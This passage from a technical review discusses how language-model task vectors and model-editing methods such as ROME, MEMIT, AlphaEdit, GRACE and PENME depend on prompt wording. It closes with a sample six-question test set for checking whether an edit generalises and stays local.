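The evidence for independence is limited because Opiełka and colleagues chose the heads using the same formats in which they tested the vectors. A new format would be a harder test. The relations are also between single words, so the results don't show that similar vectors exist for the meaning of a whole sentence.

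### Moving a task between paraphrased prompts

Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) used longer descriptions in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*. Each prompt describes a short program for the model to write, such as one that adds up the digits of a number in Python, and all the prompts end with the same words. After the model has read the prompt, the researchers block its attention to the description, so it has to write the program using only what it has stored at those final words.

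To change the task from adding the digits to multiplying them, they computed a difference between stored states and averaged it over several programming languages:

edit = average of [state(multiply) − state(add)]

The researchers added this edit to the stored state of a prompt in a language they had left out of the average. An attempt succeeded only if the resulting program passed six tests. This is stricter than checking whether the probability of one token changed, because the whole program has to do the right calculation. Most edits succeeded in two Gemma 4 models, Qwen3.6-27B and RWKV-7, a recurrent model that carries a running memory forward instead of looking back at earlier tokens.

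In the main experiments, the source and target prompts described each task in identical words, so the edit could have carried over information tied to that wording. Christensen and colleagues therefore tried four arrangements with paraphrased descriptions. In three of them, the target's wording didn't appear in any source prompt. Most edits still worked, though fewer than with identical wording. The drop was largest when the source prompts came only from the target's own programming language, and averaging over several wordings seemed to reduce it.

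Averaging probably cancels out details of wording here, as it does in Acevedo and colleagues' semantic centroids. The lower success rate shows that the stored state still depends partly on wording.

A harder test changed the wording, the programming language and the basic task together. The researchers used other tasks to compute an edit for a modification, such as squaring the result, and added the edit to the target prompt. It succeeded in 111 of 160 attempts in RWKV-7, 88 in Qwen3.6-27B, and 71 and 48 in the two Gemma models. Random vectors and edits for the wrong modification never produced the intended program. Because the test changed all three things, the failures can't be attributed to wording alone.

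Christensen and colleagues had chosen the Gemma and Qwen models because these models write good programs even without access to the description. The same edits largely failed in Mistral Small 3.2. That model may store the task at other positions, so the failure doesn't show that it lacks a reusable representation.

### Why an edit spreads to similar prompts

Model editing aims to change one fact permanently. ROME, an influential method from 2022, treats a feed-forward block as a memory that pairs keys with values. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes ROME as inserting one such pair, whose key comes from the representation of the fact's subject. For "The twin city of Pittsburgh is", the key comes from the model's internal state at "Pittsburgh", and the value is an output that leads to the new answer.

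Suppose W is the block's weight matrix, k₀ the key and v₀ the desired output. In its simplest form, the edit is

W′ = W + (v₀ − W k₀) k₀ᵀ / (k₀ · k₀)

With the new matrix, the key k₀ gives exactly v₀. But the edit also changes the output for any other key k, by

(v₀ − W k₀) × (k₀ · k) / (k₀ · k₀)

If k has the same length as k₀ and a cosine of 0.9 with it, the edit moves the output for k 90% as far as the output for k₀. With a cosine of 0.3, it moves it 30% as far. The formula has no term for whether the two prompts mean the same thing, so the edit can be only as selective as the model's representations. ROME reduces the problem by giving less weight to directions in which keys vary a lot in ordinary text. MEMIT, a later method, spreads the change over several layers.

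Word order causes another difficulty. In "Pittsburgh is a twin city of", the name comes first, so with left-to-right attention the model's state at "Pittsburgh" can't depend on the words "twin city". If the edit reaches this paraphrase through the name, it also changes the state at the name in "Pittsburgh is cold in January". Later layers then have to filter out the new information when the sentence is about the weather.

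Researchers usually judge an edit by three scores, which *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) defines in terms of the edited model's answers:

- **Success:** it gives the new answer to the original prompt.
- **Generality:** it gives the new answer to paraphrases.
- **Locality:** it gives the same answers as before to unrelated prompts.

Generality remains a weakness of model edits. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) calls it "far from satisfactory" after years of development. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* notes that an edit that works on its own prompt can fail when people ask natural questions or let the model answer freely.

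The locality score depends on which unrelated prompts are used. An edit about Pittsburgh is unlikely to affect the answer to a question about photosynthesis, so a prompt like "The twin city of Portsmouth is" provides a much harder test.

### Unrelated questions with the same words

Rizwan and colleagues tested whether shared wording affects AlphaEdit, a newer method designed to protect existing knowledge by restricting each change to directions that this knowledge doesn't use. For every edited fact, they asked about other subjects with two kinds of prompt. One copied the edited prompt and replaced only the subject, and the other asked for the same information in very different words. For the Pittsburgh example, the two might be "The twin city of Portsmouth is" and "Portsmouth is officially partnered with". A perfectly local edit would change neither answer.

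| Effect on unrelated prompts | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer changed | 56.6% | 49.3% |
| Probability that moved between likely answers | 56.1% | 49.3% |
| An edited answer appeared among the 50 most likely | 8.5% | 4.3% |

Shared wording made the disturbance worse by about 7 percentage points, but about half of the answers changed even when the wording was different. These prompts still asked for the same kind of fact as the edit, so part of the disturbance may come from the shared topic. The rest could be more general damage to the model.

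The edited answers rarely appeared even among the 50 most likely answers to other questions, so few of the changes can be due to the models repeating them. For both kinds of prompt, the ranking of likely answers after the edit was almost unrelated to the ranking before it. AlphaEdit therefore seems to have disrupted the models' knowledge of other subjects more often than it replaced that knowledge with the new fact.

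Rizwan and colleagues recommend that tests of any intervention, including steering vectors and fine-tuning, include prompts with similar words but different meanings. Their own comparison shows that a second set with different wording is also useful, because without it the 56.6% could have looked like an effect of shared words alone.

To test whether edits are sensitive to negation, *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) edited models with statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" and with negated versions of them, then gave the models affirmative and negated prompts. Adding "not" to the statement or the prompt made little difference to the models' answers. The paper argues that edits create shortcuts instead of changing what a model understands. But unedited models often repeat their usual answer after "not" too, so the editing method may not be responsible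 for all of these errors.

### Editors that look up an edit by similarity

Some editing methods leave the model's weights unchanged. GRACE and MELO store a hidden state for each edited prompt, along with the change to apply. When a new prompt produces a hidden state within a set distance of a stored one, the method applies the stored change. Otherwise, the model answers as usual.

*Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues, 2024) found that this makes the editors prone to errors when prompts share words but differ in meaning. The hidden state for "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" was often closer to the one for "The twin city of Portsmouth is", which has similar wording, than to the one for "Pittsburgh is a twin city of", which has the same meaning.

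No threshold can fix this. Suppose the Portsmouth prompt is at distance 3 from the edited prompt and the Pittsburgh paraphrase is at distance 5. A threshold of 2 applies the edit to neither prompt, a threshold of 4 applies it only to the Portsmouth prompt, and a threshold of 6 applies it to both. GRACE can store several paraphrases of each prompt to improve its coverage, but the store then grows quickly, reaching 1,682 entries for 300 edits from CounterFact.

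Their remedy, called PENME, passes the hidden states through a small additional network before measuring distances. Its training brings paraphrases together and pushes other prompts apart. If D is the distance from the edited prompt, the training penalty is

- ½ D² for a paraphrase
- ½ (m − D)² for an unrelated prompt closer than m, and 0 for one further away

With m = 2, for example, a paraphrase at distance 1 has a penalty of 0.5. An unrelated prompt at distance 0.5 has a penalty of 1.125, which falls to 0 once the network has moved the prompt to a distance of at least 2. The editor then gives each edit its own threshold, slightly larger than the distance to the furthest paraphrase in the training data. It needs to store only one entry per edit.

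Rizwan and colleagues tested the method in T5-small, GPT2-XL and Llama 2 7B and reported high scores for generality and locality. The network has much the same effect as enlarging one coordinate in the earlier example with open and closed boxes.

The remedy depends on having suitable training examples. New paraphrases tended to lie further from the edited prompt than the average training paraphrase did, and new unrelated prompts tended to lie closer to it than the nearest unrelated training prompt, so some errors near the threshold are likely. The lookalike prompts in CounterFact mostly differ from the edited prompt in a name, and training on different names may not help with changes in who did what. The other common dataset, zsRE, is easier still, because its unrelated prompts share neither words nor meaning with the edit.

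### A test set for one edit

Suppose a researcher edits a model so that its answer to "Who taught Plato?" changes from "Socrates" to "Pythagoras". Six questions are enough to check the main ways in which the edit could depend on wording:

| Type | Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Who taught Plato? | Socrates | Pythagoras |
| Paraphrase with a new verb | Who educated Plato? | Socrates | Pythagoras |
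| Paraphrase with a new structure | Plato was a student of which philosopher? | Socrates | Pythagoras |
| Role swap | Who did Plato teach? | Aristotle | Aristotle |
| Negation | Who did not teach Plato? | Anyone except Socrates | Anyone except Pythagoras |
| Same-words distractor | Who taught Aristotle? | Plato | Plato |

An edit that makes the model answer "Pythagoras" to every question about Plato would pass the tests on the original, both paraphrases and the distractor. It could even get perfect scores for success, generality and locality if none of the locality prompts mentioned Plato. The role swap would expose it, because the model would name Pythagoras as Plato's student.

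The negated question needs a comparison with the unedited model. The edit turns "Socrates" from a wrong answer into an acceptable one, and "Pythagoras" from acceptable to wrong. If the model already ignored "not" and answered "Socrates" before the edit, an answer of "Pythagoras" afterwards would only show that it still ignores "not".

If the edit changes the answer to the distractor "Who taught Aristotle?", the researcher can also ask "Aristotle was a student of which philosopher?" If only the first answer changes, the edit is probably spreading through the shared words. If both change, the edit has disturbed the model's recall of Aristotle's teacher, not just its response to one wording.
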